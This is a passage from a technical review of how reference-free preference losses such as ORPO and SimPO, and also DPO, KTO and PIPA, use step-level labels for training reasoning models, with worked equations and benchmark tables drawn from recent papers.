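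Despite their resemblance, SimPO outperformed ORPO on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instructions. Meng and colleagues tuned four chat models with each method, and SimPO's length-controlled win rate was 7 to 16 points higher every time. ORPO also scored below DPO on all four models. If step labels improve SimPO, they are worth trying with ORPO, but the size of the gain may differ.

### Step scores that choose whole answers

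The easiest way to bring step judgements into ORPO leaves the loss alone. In January 2026, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SAPO*, applied this to models of 0.5 to 2 billion parameters. (This is a different group from the one behind SVPO.) A process reward model gives every step of a sampled solution a score $\hat c_j$ between 0 and 1, and the average over the solution's $m$ steps becomes the solution's score:

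$$r(y)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}\hat c_j$$

Two solutions to the same question form a pair if their scores differ by at least a threshold $\eta$. ORPO then trains on the two complete texts with $\lambda=0.1$. (The loss as printed has no logarithm around the odds ratio, probably by mistake.)

Much of the work goes into keeping the scorer accurate as the policy changes. SAPO predicts that the first error is at the step where the score drops most, and it samples rollouts only from that step and the one before it. If the rollouts contradict the prediction, SAPO corrects the labels. It also adds the rollouts to the scorer's training data. Labelling a solution this way took between a third and a half of the computation needed for rollouts at every step.

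An earlier paper by three of the same researchers, *Learning to Reason via Self-Iterative Process Feedback for Small Language Models* (2024), used process scores to pair solutions for ORPO. In both methods, each round samples new solutions from the latest policy but restarts training from the original pretrained model. ORPO suits this procedure because it needs no separate fine-tuning stage.

The table gives percentage accuracy on GSM8K, then on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. RPO is DPO with an added fine-tuning loss. Both RPO and the GRPO runs use only outcome labels.

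| Method | Qwen-2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 34.2 / 29.3 | 22.1 / 24.0 | 39.1 / 29.6 |
| Fine-tuning on own correct solutions, then DPO | 8.3 / 16.3 | 23.9 / 26.0 | 41.0 / 18.0 |
| Three rounds of fine-tuning on own correct solutions | 40.8 / 34.0 | 29.0 / 28.3 | 48.7 / 34.2 |
| RPO | 41.6 / 36.6 | 29.3 / 28.5 | 45.4 / 34.9 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 46.2 / 35.2 | 26.5 / 25.6 | 44.7 / 33.4 |
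| SAPO, third round | 41.6 / 36.7 | 34.2 / 28.9 | 49.7 / 35.4 |

SAPO came first in five of the six result columns, but on MBPP, which has only 500 problems, it led RPO by half a point or less. More strikingly, plain DPO collapsed, but both methods that combine a preference term with fine-tuning on good solutions avoided this. This suggests that small models need the fine-tuning term more than they need step scores.

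The ablations on GSM8K come closer to measuring what the step scores contributed.

| Version of SAPO | Qwen-2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 41.6% | 34.2% |
| No scorer: the final answer decides the pairs | 40.7% | 32.8% |
| Scorer trained on labels from final answers | 39.7% | 32.4% |
| Rollouts check a random step, not the largest drop | 40.9% | 31.7% |
| Scorer gets no extra examples from rollouts | 40.3% | 33.7% |

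Choosing pairs by step scores instead of final answers raised accuracy by 0.9 and 1.4 points, or 12 and 19 questions out of 1,319. Each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the benefit could be small or absent. Using a scorer trained on outcome labels gave slightly worse results than using no scorer.

One would expect a small benefit, because SAPO discards most of the information in the step scores. With the values from the shirt example as scores, the solution that ends in 66 averages 0.83 and the one that ends in 68 averages 0.25, so they would form a pair. The step scores also show that the error began with the tax, but the average hides this, and ORPO lowers the odds of the whole rejected solution, including the correct sale price. Correct filler steps also dilute the effect of a mistake on the average.

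*SPARE* (2025) uses a language model to label all the steps of a solution in one pass by comparing them with a reference solution. It also trained policies with ORPO. On GSM8K, performance levelled off after the first round, and the paper reports degradation with ORPO. This problem did not occur on its other datasets.

### Pairs that branch at a chosen step

Another use of step values is to choose where two answers diverge. Yu and colleagues branch at the step with the highest advantage. With ORPO as the loss, this method scored slightly higher than ordinary ORPO on all seven of their tests.

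Both answers now begin with the same steps, which the developer can treat as part of the question or as part of the answers. This choice doesn't affect the DPO loss, because the shared steps cancel, but it does change the ORPO loss.

Write $u$ for a text's average log-probability. Its log odds are $u-\log(1-e^{u})$, a curve whose slope, $1/(1-e^{u})$, changes with $u$. Adding the same shared steps to two texts moves both of them along this curve, to places where the slope is different, so the gap between their log odds changes. For two texts of equal length $N$ that share the steps $p$,

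$$\frac{\partial \log \mathrm{OR}}{\partial\log\pi_\theta(p\mid x)}=\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1}{1-P_w}-\frac{1}{1-P_l}\right)$$

where $P_w$ and $P_l$ are the length-normalised probabilities of the complete texts. In DPO this derivative is exactly zero. Here it is positive when the policy ranks the pair correctly and negative when it doesn't, so a wrongly ranked pair pushes down the correct steps that both texts share.

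Suppose the shared steps in the shirt example are 40 tokens long.

| What the odds cover | Log-probability of the shared steps | Log odds ratio | DPO's implicit reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tax step alone | – | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| Shared steps and tax step | −20 | 0.074 | 0.08 |
| Shared steps and tax step | −10 | 0.124 | 0.08 |

The policy's choice between the two taxes is the same in all three rows. ORPO's loss falls between the second and third rows only because the shared text becomes more likely.

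Unequal lengths increase the leak. If the preferred continuation has 40 tokens and the rejected one 10, with the same average log-probabilities as before, the odds term pushes the shared steps down about a sixth as hard as it pushes the preferred continuation up. At $\lambda=0.1$ this hardly matters, because the fine-tuning term also covers the shared steps and raises them about 40 times as strongly as the odds term lowers them. A larger $\lambda$ or a fine-tuning term restricted to the continuation would remove that protection.

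Dilution is the bigger problem. When the odds include the shared steps, the odds term pushes the good tax step only a tenth as hard as it would if it covered that step alone. SimPO avoids the first problem when the two texts are equally long, since it is linear in the average log-probabilities, but it dilutes the signal in the same way. A developer who already knows where two answers branch should therefore put the shared steps in the question so that the odds exclude them.

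### An odds ratio for single steps

The remaining option applies the odds ratio to the two sibling steps only. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* describes step-wise losses for DPO and KTO, but there seems to be no published one for ORPO. The derivation here is this reference's own and is untested. With $s$ for the prefix and $a_w$ and $a_l$ for the steps, the direct translation is

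$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{step}}=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log P_\theta(a_w\mid s)-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(a_w\mid s)}{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(a_l\mid s)}\right)\right]$$

where $P_\theta(a\mid s)$ averages over the tokens of the step. The tax steps have 10 tokens each. The table starts from the probabilities before preference training, which in the earlier examples were those of the reference model.

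| | Good step, before | Bad step, before | Good step, now | Bad step, now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | −1.5 | −2.0 | −1.1 | −2.4 |
| Average per token | −0.15 | −0.20 | −0.11 | −0.24 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.861 | 0.819 | 0.896 | 0.787 |
| Odds | 6.2 | 4.5 | 8.6 | 3.7 |

The log odds ratio has risen from 0.31 to 0.85, and the odds-ratio loss has fallen from 0.55 to 0.36. DPO's loss starts at 0.693 for every pair because it measures change from the reference model. ORPO's odds-ratio loss starts lower for this pair because the policy already gave the right tax higher odds, and it would start above 0.693 if the policy gave the mistake higher odds. ORPO therefore trains harder on real errors, but also on correct steps that the policy gives a low probability only because of their wording.

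At $\lambda=0.1$ the total loss is $0.11+0.036$, or about 0.15. The fine-tuning term raises the good step's log-probability with a coefficient of 0.1, and the odds term adds 0.029, so roughly three-quarters of the upward push on the good step would come from plain imitation. The odds term also lowers the bad step's log-probability with a coefficient of 0.014.

Like step-level DPO with fixed labels, ORPO's odds term has no finite optimum. It is also less exact than DPO, even with ideal random labels. With those labels, DPO's optimum reweights the reference model by the exponential of a reward, while ORPO's would make differences in log odds equal differences in reward, ignoring how likely each step was before training.

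ORPO can still learn from good steps without siblings through its fine-tuning term, but it can't use bad steps that lack siblings, so KTO is the better choice for a dataset with many of them.

### Short steps and unequal steps

Whether an arithmetic step is correct often depends on one token. Suppose the policy is nearly certain of every word in the tax step except the number, so that the totals of −1.1 and −2.4 come from that token. Adding predictable words to both steps then affects the two reference-free losses very differently.

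| Tokens in each step | ORPO's log odds ratio | Gap in average log-probability (SimPO, before $\beta$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.61 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.013 |

As steps get longer, SimPO's gap shrinks in inverse proportion to their length, while ORPO's approaches $\log(2.4/1.1)=0.78$. For predictable text, the odds are roughly the number of tokens divided by the negative log-probability of the whole step, so the number of tokens cancels when both steps have the same length. This favours ORPO for step-level work, because the signal from one wrong digit persists even in a wordy step.

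Length normalisation distorts the comparison when only one step is wordy. If the bad step carries 10 extra predictable tokens, its odds rise from 3.7 to 7.8, almost level with the good step, although the policy is no more likely to make the mistake. With 20 extra tokens, its odds reach 12 and exceed those of the good step. ORPO would then push hard against a step that the policy already disfavours. The same problem affects whole answers, but sibling steps can easily differ in length by a factor of three. Pairing steps of similar length would limit the problem. For steps of only a few tokens, a developer could also drop the normalisation and use the true odds.

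The multiplier $1/(1-P)$ is large for short, nearly certain steps, but this is mostly harmless because the log-probability of a nearly certain token barely responds to changes in the network's output. For a one-token step, the two effects cancel exactly. However, the fine-tuning term's gradient shrinks on tokens the policy has already learned, while the odds term's doesn't, so the odds term can keep pushing a familiar step towards certainty as long as its sibling remains competitive.

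### What the fine-tuning term should cover

Applying ORPO directly to step-level preference pairs limits its fine-tuning term to the preferred step. A pretrained model whose only targets are isolated middle steps never learns to start or finish a solution, so it would still need the separate SFT stage that ORPO is meant to remove.

The alternative is to fine-tune on a complete correct solution $y_w$ that contains the preferred step:

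$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log P_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(a_w\mid s)}{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(a_l\mid s)}\right)\right]$$

The same $\lambda$ therefore gives the odds term more relative weight in longer solutions. The fine-tuning term's coefficient on each token's log-probability is 0.02 in a 50-token solution and 0.002 in a 500-token solution, while the odds term's coefficient on the good tax step stays at 0.029 for $\lambda=0.1$. A $\lambda$ that made the odds term a minor correction for single steps would make it the dominant influence on those steps in a long solution, so $\lambda$ should shrink as solutions grow, or the fine-tuning term should sum over tokens rather than average.

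If one solution supplies pairs at several steps, the fine-tuning term should count that solution once, not once per pair. In pairs that teach repair, the prefix contains a deliberate mistake. The fine-tuning term has to skip this prefix, because fine-tuning on the complete solution would teach the policy to make that mistake.

### What restrains the policy

DPO and KTO measure how far the model being trained has moved from a frozen model. ORPO has no frozen model, so its main restraint is the fine-tuning term, which keeps probability on text that somebody has judged good. SAPO adds a second restraint by returning to the pretrained model each round, which stops changes from compounding.

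SimPO has no fine-tuning term either, but Meng and colleagues found a reasonably small KL divergence from the starting model. They attribute this to a low learning rate, training data from many domains and the general robustness of language models. They saw no collapse with proper tuning, but acknowledge that a policy could in principle reach a low loss while its output degenerates. Step-level datasets often consist entirely of mathematics, so they lack the range of domains that Meng and colleagues credit.

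ORPO models also vary their answers less. Hong and colleagues sampled five replies to each prompt and measured their average similarity, where 1 means identical. For Phi-2, it was 0.89 with ORPO and 0.80 with SFT and DPO. For Llama-2, it was 0.90 with ORPO and 0.89 with SFT and DPO. When a policy gives much the same next step every time, sibling steps are harder to collect in later rounds.

Removing the reference model saves a modest amount of time and memory. SimPO, which also omits it, cut training time by about 20% and memory by about 10% compared with a standard DPO implementation, and Meng and colleagues note that DPO could match the memory saving by computing the reference probabilities separately. When step labels come from rollouts, generating them usually takes far more compute than running the reference model. ORPO's greater advantage for step-level training is that it merges two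 training stages into one.

### A value term for ORPO

SVPO ties the gap in implicit reward to the gap in estimated value. The same idea works without a reference model if the log odds ratio replaces the implicit reward gap:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{value}}=\mu\left(\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(a_w\mid s)}{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(a_l\mid s)}-\kappa\,\mathrm{sg}[\Delta v]\right)^2$$

Here $\Delta v$ is the difference between the value head's outputs for the two steps, $\mathrm{sg}$ again treats it as a constant, $\mu$ is the weight of the term and $\kappa$ sets the scale. The value head takes the policy's internal representation as input, so it needs no reference model. This term is also untested.

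ORPO has no $\beta$, so the scale of the step values needs checking. On SVPO's range from −1 to 1, the values of the tax steps differ by 1.5. With $\kappa=1$ and the good step unchanged, reaching a log odds ratio of 1.5 would require the probability of the bad step to fall from 0.09 to 0.015. This is a far smaller change than the 3.3-million-fold change in odds under the DPO version at $\beta=0.1$. If values run from 0 to 1, the target is only 0.75. The policy's log odds ratio is already 0.85, so the term would start to weaken its preference for the right tax. Setting $\kappa=2$ would bring the target back to 1.5.

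With the odds term at $\lambda=0.1$ and an exact value head, the two terms balance at these log odds ratios:

| Weight $\mu$ | Value gap of 1.5 | Value gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No finite optimum | No finite optimum |
| 0.001 (SVPO's weight) | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

A weight near 0.1 is enough to make the preference follow the value. This is about a tenth of what SVPO would need, because ORPO's preference term is about a tenth as strong. The table omits the fine-tuning term, which would raise the ratios.

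Step length is a problem here too. With 10-token steps, the policy must make the good step about 22 times as likely as the bad one to reach a target of 1.5. With 100-token steps and the same average log-probability in the good step, it must make the good step about 27 trillion times as likely.

The missing reference model causes a more serious problem. Two correct steps with the same value should keep their original relative probabilities, and in the DPO version they do. In ORPO, a value gap of zero makes equal odds the target, so the term would promote an awkward wording until it matched the natural one. Penalizing the policy only when its log odds ratio falls short of the target would avoid this, but would also remove the finite optimum. Excluding pairs with small value gaps would keep the optimum and prevent most of the harm.

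### Local pairs under SimPO

The closest tests of these ideas use SimPO and put the shared steps in the question. *MDPO* trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on 30,000 pairs of three kinds. The first kind compares complete solutions, the second branches where the share of failed continuations rises from one step to the next, and the third corrects a calculation error that GPT-4 has located. All three apply the SimPO loss to the text after a shared prefix, and the loss is defined so that this text runs to the end of the solution.

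| Training of Qwen2-7B-Instruct | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 54.2% |
| DPO | 81.9% | 54.6% |
| SimPO on whole solutions | 82.1% | 54.9% |
| Step-DPO | 82.1% | 55.1% |
| MDPO | 83.4% | 56.5% |

MDPO's lead of 1.6 points over whole-solution SimPO on MATH is about two standard errors, but the pairs differ in more than where they branch. The calculation data includes new problems with larger numbers. Trained on that data alone, the model rose from 42.1% to 45.5% on a version of GSM8K with harder arithmetic, while Step-DPO reached 42.9%. Practice with large numbers could explain much of that gain. The rule for finding bad steps is also loose because it counts any rise in the failure rate, which a harmless step will often show in a small sample.

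In *SteadyThought*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply SimPO to a larger unit, the "thought". They split a reasoning model's output wherever the model changes direction, which they detect from phrases such as "alternatively" or from a jump in the model's uncertainty. They then make the model continue from the end of a thought while suppressing words that signal another change. If this continuation reaches the right answer, it becomes the preferred text, and the original continuation, which changed direction, becomes the rejected text.

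The prompt contains the question and the current thought but none of the earlier thoughts. Both continuations share this prompt, so the comparison is formally fair. But the model generated the rejected continuation with the earlier thoughts in its context, so that continuation may refer to things the prompt leaves out.

Peng and colleagues compared losses and units directly. Each cell gives accuracy, then the average number of tokens. The team ran AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, eight times.

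| Training of Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4% / 4,724 | 62.1% / 10,895 |
| DPO after the current thought | 92.8% / 4,594 | 60.0% / 10,628 |
| SimPO on whole answers | 93.6% / 2,908 | 60.8% / 9,151 |
| SimPO after the current thought | 93.4% / 2,139 | 64.6% / 7,640 |

The differences in accuracy are too small to support much of a conclusion, but the differences in length are clearer. Training with SimPO on single thoughts instead of whole answers cut another quarter of the tokens on MATH-500, while DPO on the same thoughts cut almost none. Peng and colleagues attribute DPO's result to its sensitivity to length, since the preferred continuations are usually much shorter. A distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern. After training, the models also recovered more often when they had to continue from a wrong first thought. Qwen3-8B's recovery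 rate rose from 23.5% to 26.6%, and the smaller model's rose from 13.2% to 20.3%.

These pairs reward persistence and brevity more than correct steps, so they are weak evidence of how well a reference-free loss would use labels for single mistakes. In a side experiment more relevant to ORPO, Peng and colleagues also fine-tuned on the preferred texts without any contrast, which is what ORPO's first term does. On the small model, this reduced MATH-500 accuracy from 82.0% to 80.4% when the target was the whole answer and to 78.0% when it was only the continuation. The continuation alone was also the worse target on AIME, and on both tests with the larger model. The gaps between the two targets are small, from 0.4 to 2.4 points, but they all favour applying the fine-tuning term to the full solution.

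## The same step data under different losses

Once a developer has solutions and step labels, their choice of loss determines how much of that data they can train on.

### Counting the training items

Suppose the policy samples eight solutions to one problem, each with six steps. Five reach the right answer, and the other three first go wrong at steps 2, 4 and 5. A judge labels every step up to and including the first error and leaves the seven later steps unlabelled, which gives 38 correct steps and 3 mistakes.

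KTO can train on all 41 steps, but step-level DPO can't train on any of them because it needs a correct and an incorrect step with the same prefix. Independently sampled solutions share only the question, so the only steps with the same prefix are the eight first steps, and all of those are correct. ORPO has no step pairs either, although its fine-tuning term can still learn from the five correct solutions.

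To get sibling steps, the developer can go back to the three first errors and sample a correction for each, as Step-DPO does, or use tree search from the start. A small tree might follow one correct six-step solution and sample five candidates for each step, three good and two bad. It would hold only 30 steps, but each prefix would give six pairs of a good and a bad step.

| Data from one problem | DPO | KTO | ORPO |
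|---|---|---|---|
| Eight solutions, outcome labels | 15 pairs | 8 solutions | 15 pairs |
| Eight solutions, step labels | None | 41 steps | 5 solutions, for fine-tuning only |
| The same, plus a correction of each first error | 3 pairs | 44 steps | 3 pairs and 5 solutions |
| One search tree | 36 pairs | 30 steps | 36 pairs and 1 solution |

The differences are smaller than the raw counts suggest. Five siblings have only four independent gaps, so the tree's 36 pairs contain 24 independent comparisons. KTO's 41 steps include only three mistakes, and each would need about 8 to 13 times the weight of a correct step to keep the classes in the recommended balance.

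Pairs also take more computation. KTO gets the log-ratios of all the steps in a solution from one pass, so it processes 48 steps of text for the eight solutions. Each of the tree's 36 pairs includes its prefix twice, once for each step being compared, so the pairs total 252 steps of text unless the software reuses the shared prefix. KTO's extra pass to estimate its reference point offsets some of this saving.

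If the labels come from rollouts, eight per step means 320 completions for the eight solutions, since the last step of each needs none. These completions can also supply preference pairs, since any success and any failure that start from the same prefix form a pair.

DPO and KTO keep both the policy and the reference model in memory during training, while ORPO keeps only the policy. A common way of training all the weights takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter policy, not counting intermediate results. The frozen reference model adds 2 bytes per parameter, or 14 gigabytes, so ORPO saves about a ninth of the total. With adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to a frozen network, ORPO may save no memory for weights, because DPO and KTO can get the reference model by switching the policy's adapters off. A judge or process reward model can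 be much larger than the policy or reference model, but the developer can unload it before preference training starts.

### Branching at the critical step

GPO, Yu and colleagues' method, builds pairs that share an opening and trains on them with several losses. The base model, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, first attempts each problem eight times, and only problems with both right and wrong attempts stay in the training set. GPO splits each solution at its line breaks, merges steps of fewer than 30 words into the previous step, and allows at most 15 steps. It estimates each step's value from four rollouts. It treats the step that raises the value most as the critical one, and the model writes a good and a bad continuation from there.

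The controls use ordinary pairs of right and wrong solutions from the first eight attempts. KTO receives the same pairs as the other losses, split into separate good and bad examples. Every loss covers the whole answer, so the experiment tests where pairs should branch rather than testing a step-level loss. Each cell below gives percentage accuracy with ordinary pairs, then with GPO's pairs. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version.

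| Loss | MATH-500 | GSM8K | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 82.4 → 86.8 | 86.1 → 88.5 | 57.1 → 58.9 | 48.3 → 51.9 |
| KTO | 77.2 → 79.6 | 89.3 → 90.3 | 59.4 → 61.4 | 49.0 → 50.5 |
| SimPO | 72.2 → 74.0 | 86.6 → 88.4 | 56.9 → 57.4 | 45.7 → 47.7 |
| ORPO | 75.2 → 78.2 | 87.3 → 88.2 | 57.7 → 58.7 | 46.7 → 48.7 |

Branching improved results for every loss on all seven tests. Some gains are tiny, such as one or two problems out of 30 on the two AIME competition sets. But the 1.9-point gains for DPO and KTO on MMLU are unlikely to be due to chance, because that test has 14,042 questions.

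On MATH-500, DPO gained more than KTO, perhaps because the shared opening cancels exactly in DPO but only roughly in KTO. However, KTO gained just as much on MMLU, so cancellation can't be the whole explanation. Neither loss is better on every benchmark. With GPO's pairs, DPO leads on MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro, and KTO leads on GSM8K and MMLU.

Four rollouts per step give a noisy estimate of which step is critical. Even if every step in a 15-step solution left the chance of success at one half, the largest estimated gain from a single step would average about 0.6. The choice of step still seems to matter. With PPO, branching at random steps gave 79.9% on MATH-500, compared with 79.6% for ordinary PPO and 87.9% for branching at the estimated critical step. Results improved further with more rollouts, up to about 12 per step.

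Yu and colleagues also asked 50 students to pick the most critical of four steps in each of five failed solutions. Between 44% and 88% picked the step GPO had chosen, against 25% expected by chance. The students were looking for the cause of the failure, so this agreement is less reassuring than it sounds. In a problem about counting household objects, GPO's step was the miscount, which should lower the value more than any other step, not raise it.

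Preparing the data took 1.8 times as long as preparing ordinary pairs. This ratio probably grows with solution length, since a solution at the 15-step limit needs up to 60 partial completions. For very long solutions, Yu and colleagues treat every 15 lines as one step. On 200 long reasoning questions, DPO with these longer steps scored 36.0%, compared with 29.0% for ordinary DPO. They did not give the ordinary methods extra pairs to match the extra computation, so it is unclear how much of GPO's lead would remain if they had.

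### Sibling replies under five losses

*Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2025) includes a comparison that comes closer to testing step-level losses. Each step is one reply to a distressed person and the strategy behind it, such as validating an emotion or planning together. Starting from 100 dialogues, a tree search tries different replies to the same conversation history, and GPT-4o-mini scores them. Replies with a value above 0.5 become preferred and their siblings below 0.5 become rejected, which yields about 3,100 preferred and 8,200 rejected replies. For KTO, the team splits the preferred-rejected pairs into single replies and removes duplicates.

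The table gives the macro F1 score for choosing the right strategy, with all strategies weighted equally. IPO is a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two log-ratios instead of an ever larger one.

| Model | Weights trained | SFT | DPO | IPO | KTO | SimPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | All | 30.3 | 33.1 | 35.5 | 32.6 | 29.1 | 30.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adapters | 31.3 | 34.5 | 33.0 | 32.8 | 33.4 | 31.5 |
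| Qwen2.5-7B | All | 21.7 | 28.8 | 25.1 | 25.6 | 23.5 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Adapters | 21.5 | 23.2 | 22.7 | 22.9 | 25.9 | 22.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | All | 32.5 | 35.6 | 32.0 | 39.7 | 26.7 | 34.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Adapters | 31.4 | 35.8 | 34.2 | 35.9 | 35.0 | 32.4 |
| Average | | 28.1 | 31.8 | 30.4 | 31.6 | 28.9 | 29.0 |

DPO and KTO are level on average, and four different losses come first in at least one row. ORPO beats SFT every time, but never by more than 2.3 points. Zhao and colleagues write that every preference method outperformed SFT, but in their own results SimPO falls below it twice and IPO once. KTO's one consistent advantage over DPO is that, in five of the six settings, it leaves the model less prone to favour certain strategies regardless of the conversation.

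### A retrieval model that learned poorly from KTO

KTO did much worse in *PRO-Step*, which trains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, often several times. A step is usually one search or the final answer, along with the reasoning before it.

The labels come from a chain of models. QwQ-32B marked 109,664 steps as good or bad, judging both their logic and whether the retrieved passages supported them. A model with 8 billion parameters learned to reproduce these verdicts, with written reasons. A tree search then sampled three next steps from each prefix and ranked them by

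$$V(s) = \bar Q(s) + 0.3\,\hat r(s)$$

where $\hat r$ is the smaller model's verdict, 0 or 1, and $\bar Q$ is an average of the rewards found further down the tree, based mainly on how well the final answers match the known one. After a filter for clear differences in outcome, 15,877 sibling pairs remained. Dropping the filter gave 39,578 pairs and almost the same accuracy, so pairs with small differences added little.

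The table shows exact match, the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer. PopQA questions need one fact, and the others need several.

| Training | PopQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Bamboogle | MuSiQue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on preferred steps | 38.8 | 36.7 | 32.9 | 31.2 | 11.3 | 30.2 |
| KTO | 41.8 | 32.3 | 36.1 | 20.8 | 8.9 | 28.0 |
| DPO | 40.5 | 38.7 | 44.1 | 36.8 | 12.5 | 34.5 |

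*PRO-Step* concludes that pairwise contrast is essential. DPO leads by a wide margin, but KTO trails fine-tuning almost entirely because of Bamboogle, which has 125 questions and counts for a fifth of the average. Without Bamboogle, KTO and fine-tuning both average about 30%, and DPO averages 34%.

It is also unclear what KTO trained on. The main text describes unpaired binary correctness labels. If so, KTO and DPO differed in both loss and signal, because the ranking behind DPO's pairs also used the outcomes. The appendix instead lists DPO's own 15,877 preferred steps as desirable and its 15,877 rejected steps as undesirable. In that case the steps were the same, but the labels would suit KTO badly. Suppose three sibling steps have values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. They form three pairs, and the middle step is preferred in one and rejected in another. DPO learns the order of the three. KTO sees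 the middle step once as desirable and once as undesirable, and the two effects roughly cancel.

KTO also used a quarter of DPO's learning rate. Under DPO, raising the weight of the verdict from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered the average by 3.1 points, but raising it further to 1 recovered 2 of those points. This erratic pattern suggests that separate training runs can differ by a few points, which is less than DPO's lead over KTO but more than fine-tuning's lead over KTO.

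The verdicts did help DPO. On the same trees, ranking by outcomes alone gave an average of 32.7, and 40.3% of correct answers relied on a flawed earlier step, compared with 26.8% with the verdicts.

The team checked the labels behind those verdicts by having Claude Opus 4.7 relabel 500 of QwQ's steps using the same rules. Cohen's κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

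| Type of step | Steps audited | Agreement | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 200 | 91.0% | 0.82 |
| Search | 249 | 77.1% | 0.52 |
| Reasoning only | 50 | 56.0% | 0.12 |
| All | 499 | 80.6% | 0.61 |

The poor result for reasoning-only steps hardly matters, since they make up 0.5% of the training labels. Searches matter more, because the two models disagreed on nearly a quarter of them and 57.5% of the DPO pairs compare one search with another. The low weight on the verdict and the filter on outcomes limit the damage for DPO, but a KTO run that relied on the verdicts alone would have had neither protection.

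The team also tried to produce better preferred steps. For 1,456 questions that the policy had failed, they put the judge's written criticism into the prompt and had the base model continue from the last sound step. This expanded the data to 20,567 pairs. The DPO loss fell to 0.22, from 0.42 with the original pairs, and the share of training pairs ranked correctly rose from 81% to 91%, but exact match dropped from 34.5 to 23.8, and scores fell on every test.

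The new steps often discussed the criticism, which is absent when the model answers real questions. According to the team, the policy learned to imitate this commentary. The two steps in a pair were no longer true siblings, because they shared a prefix in the training file but the model had written one of them after a different prompt. Step-DPO found slightly worse results when GPT-4 wrote the corrections. Here the base model wrote its own corrections and the results were much worse, so it is not enough for the steps to come from the right model.

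### DPO and KTO as one estimation problem

*PIPA* (Wang, Li and Liu, 2025) derives both DPO and KTO from the problem of estimating the distribution of correct answers from a set of labelled answers, where $c = 1$ marks a correct answer and $c = 0$ a wrong one. Supervised fine-tuning estimates this distribution from the correct answers alone. Wrong answers can improve the estimate only if some assumption connects them to the correct ones.

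On this reading, DPO and KTO assume that the reference model is the distribution of wrong answers, and the trained policy is the distribution of correct ones. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that an answer is correct:

$$P(c=1\mid x,y)=\sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{P(c=0\mid x)}{P(c=1\mid x)}\right)$$

KTO with $\beta=1$ and equal weights maximises the average probability that this formula assigns to the true label, with the reference point $z_0$ in place of the last term. DPO assumes that right and wrong answers are equally common, and maximises the log-probability of picking the correct answer in a pair.

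The reference point is thus also the log odds that an answer to this question is wrong. A KL estimate of 2 in KTO is equivalent to assuming $e^2$, or about 7.4, wrong answers for every right one, however easy the question is. Wang and colleagues reasonably find this unnatural.

They propose two replacements. PIPA-N keeps the reference model as the distribution of wrong answers but learns the odds with a small output head on the policy. PIPA-M assumes that the reference model writes a mixture of right and wrong answers, which is closer to how such data usually arises. For a step $a$ after prefix $s$, Bayes' rule then gives

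$$P(c=1\mid s,a)=\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,g(s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}$$

where $g(s)$ is the head's estimate of the chance of a correct label given the prefix. In practice both versions work token by token. Training raises the log of this probability for tokens labelled correct and the log of its complement for tokens labelled wrong.

PIPA-M has an attractive consequence that the paper does not spell out. If the labels are outcomes and the reference model wrote the solutions, the left-hand side is the step value $Q(s,a)$ and $g(s)$ is the prefix value $V(s)$. The best policy is then

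$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

In the shirt example, the probability of the right tax rises from 0.22 to 0.31, and the probability of the wrong tax falls from 0.14 to 0.03. The odds of the right tax over the wrong one rise by a factor of 7, the same as at the optimum of whole-answer DPO with $\beta=0.1$. So, unlike step-level DPO, PIPA-M has a finite optimum even with fixed binary labels.

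### PIPA's tests with and without step labels

Wang and colleagues took their data from AlphaMath's tree search on GSM8K and MATH training problems. The search gives each step a value between −1 and 1. The full set has more incorrect solutions than correct ones. For the paired setting, they matched each correct solution with an incorrect one and discarded the rest. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter maths models on the correct solutions before preference training. Each cell gives percentage accuracy on GSM8K, then on MATH.

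| Data | Loss | DeepSeek, answer labels | DeepSeek, step labels | Qwen, answer labels | Qwen, step labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | DPO | 68.4 / 46.9 | 68.5 / 47.0 | 67.2 / 47.8 | 66.1 / 48.4 |
| Paired | KTO | 76.7 / 47.4 | 75.4 / 47.4 | 62.5 / 46.5 | 62.5 / 45.6 |
| Paired | PIPA-M | 79.1 / 50.8 | 79.2 / 51.9 | 73.8 / 51.6 | 74.9 / 53.3 |
| Paired | PIPA-N | 80.3 / 52.3 | 78.7 / 52.5 | 70.9 / 47.3 | 73.8 / 49.1 |
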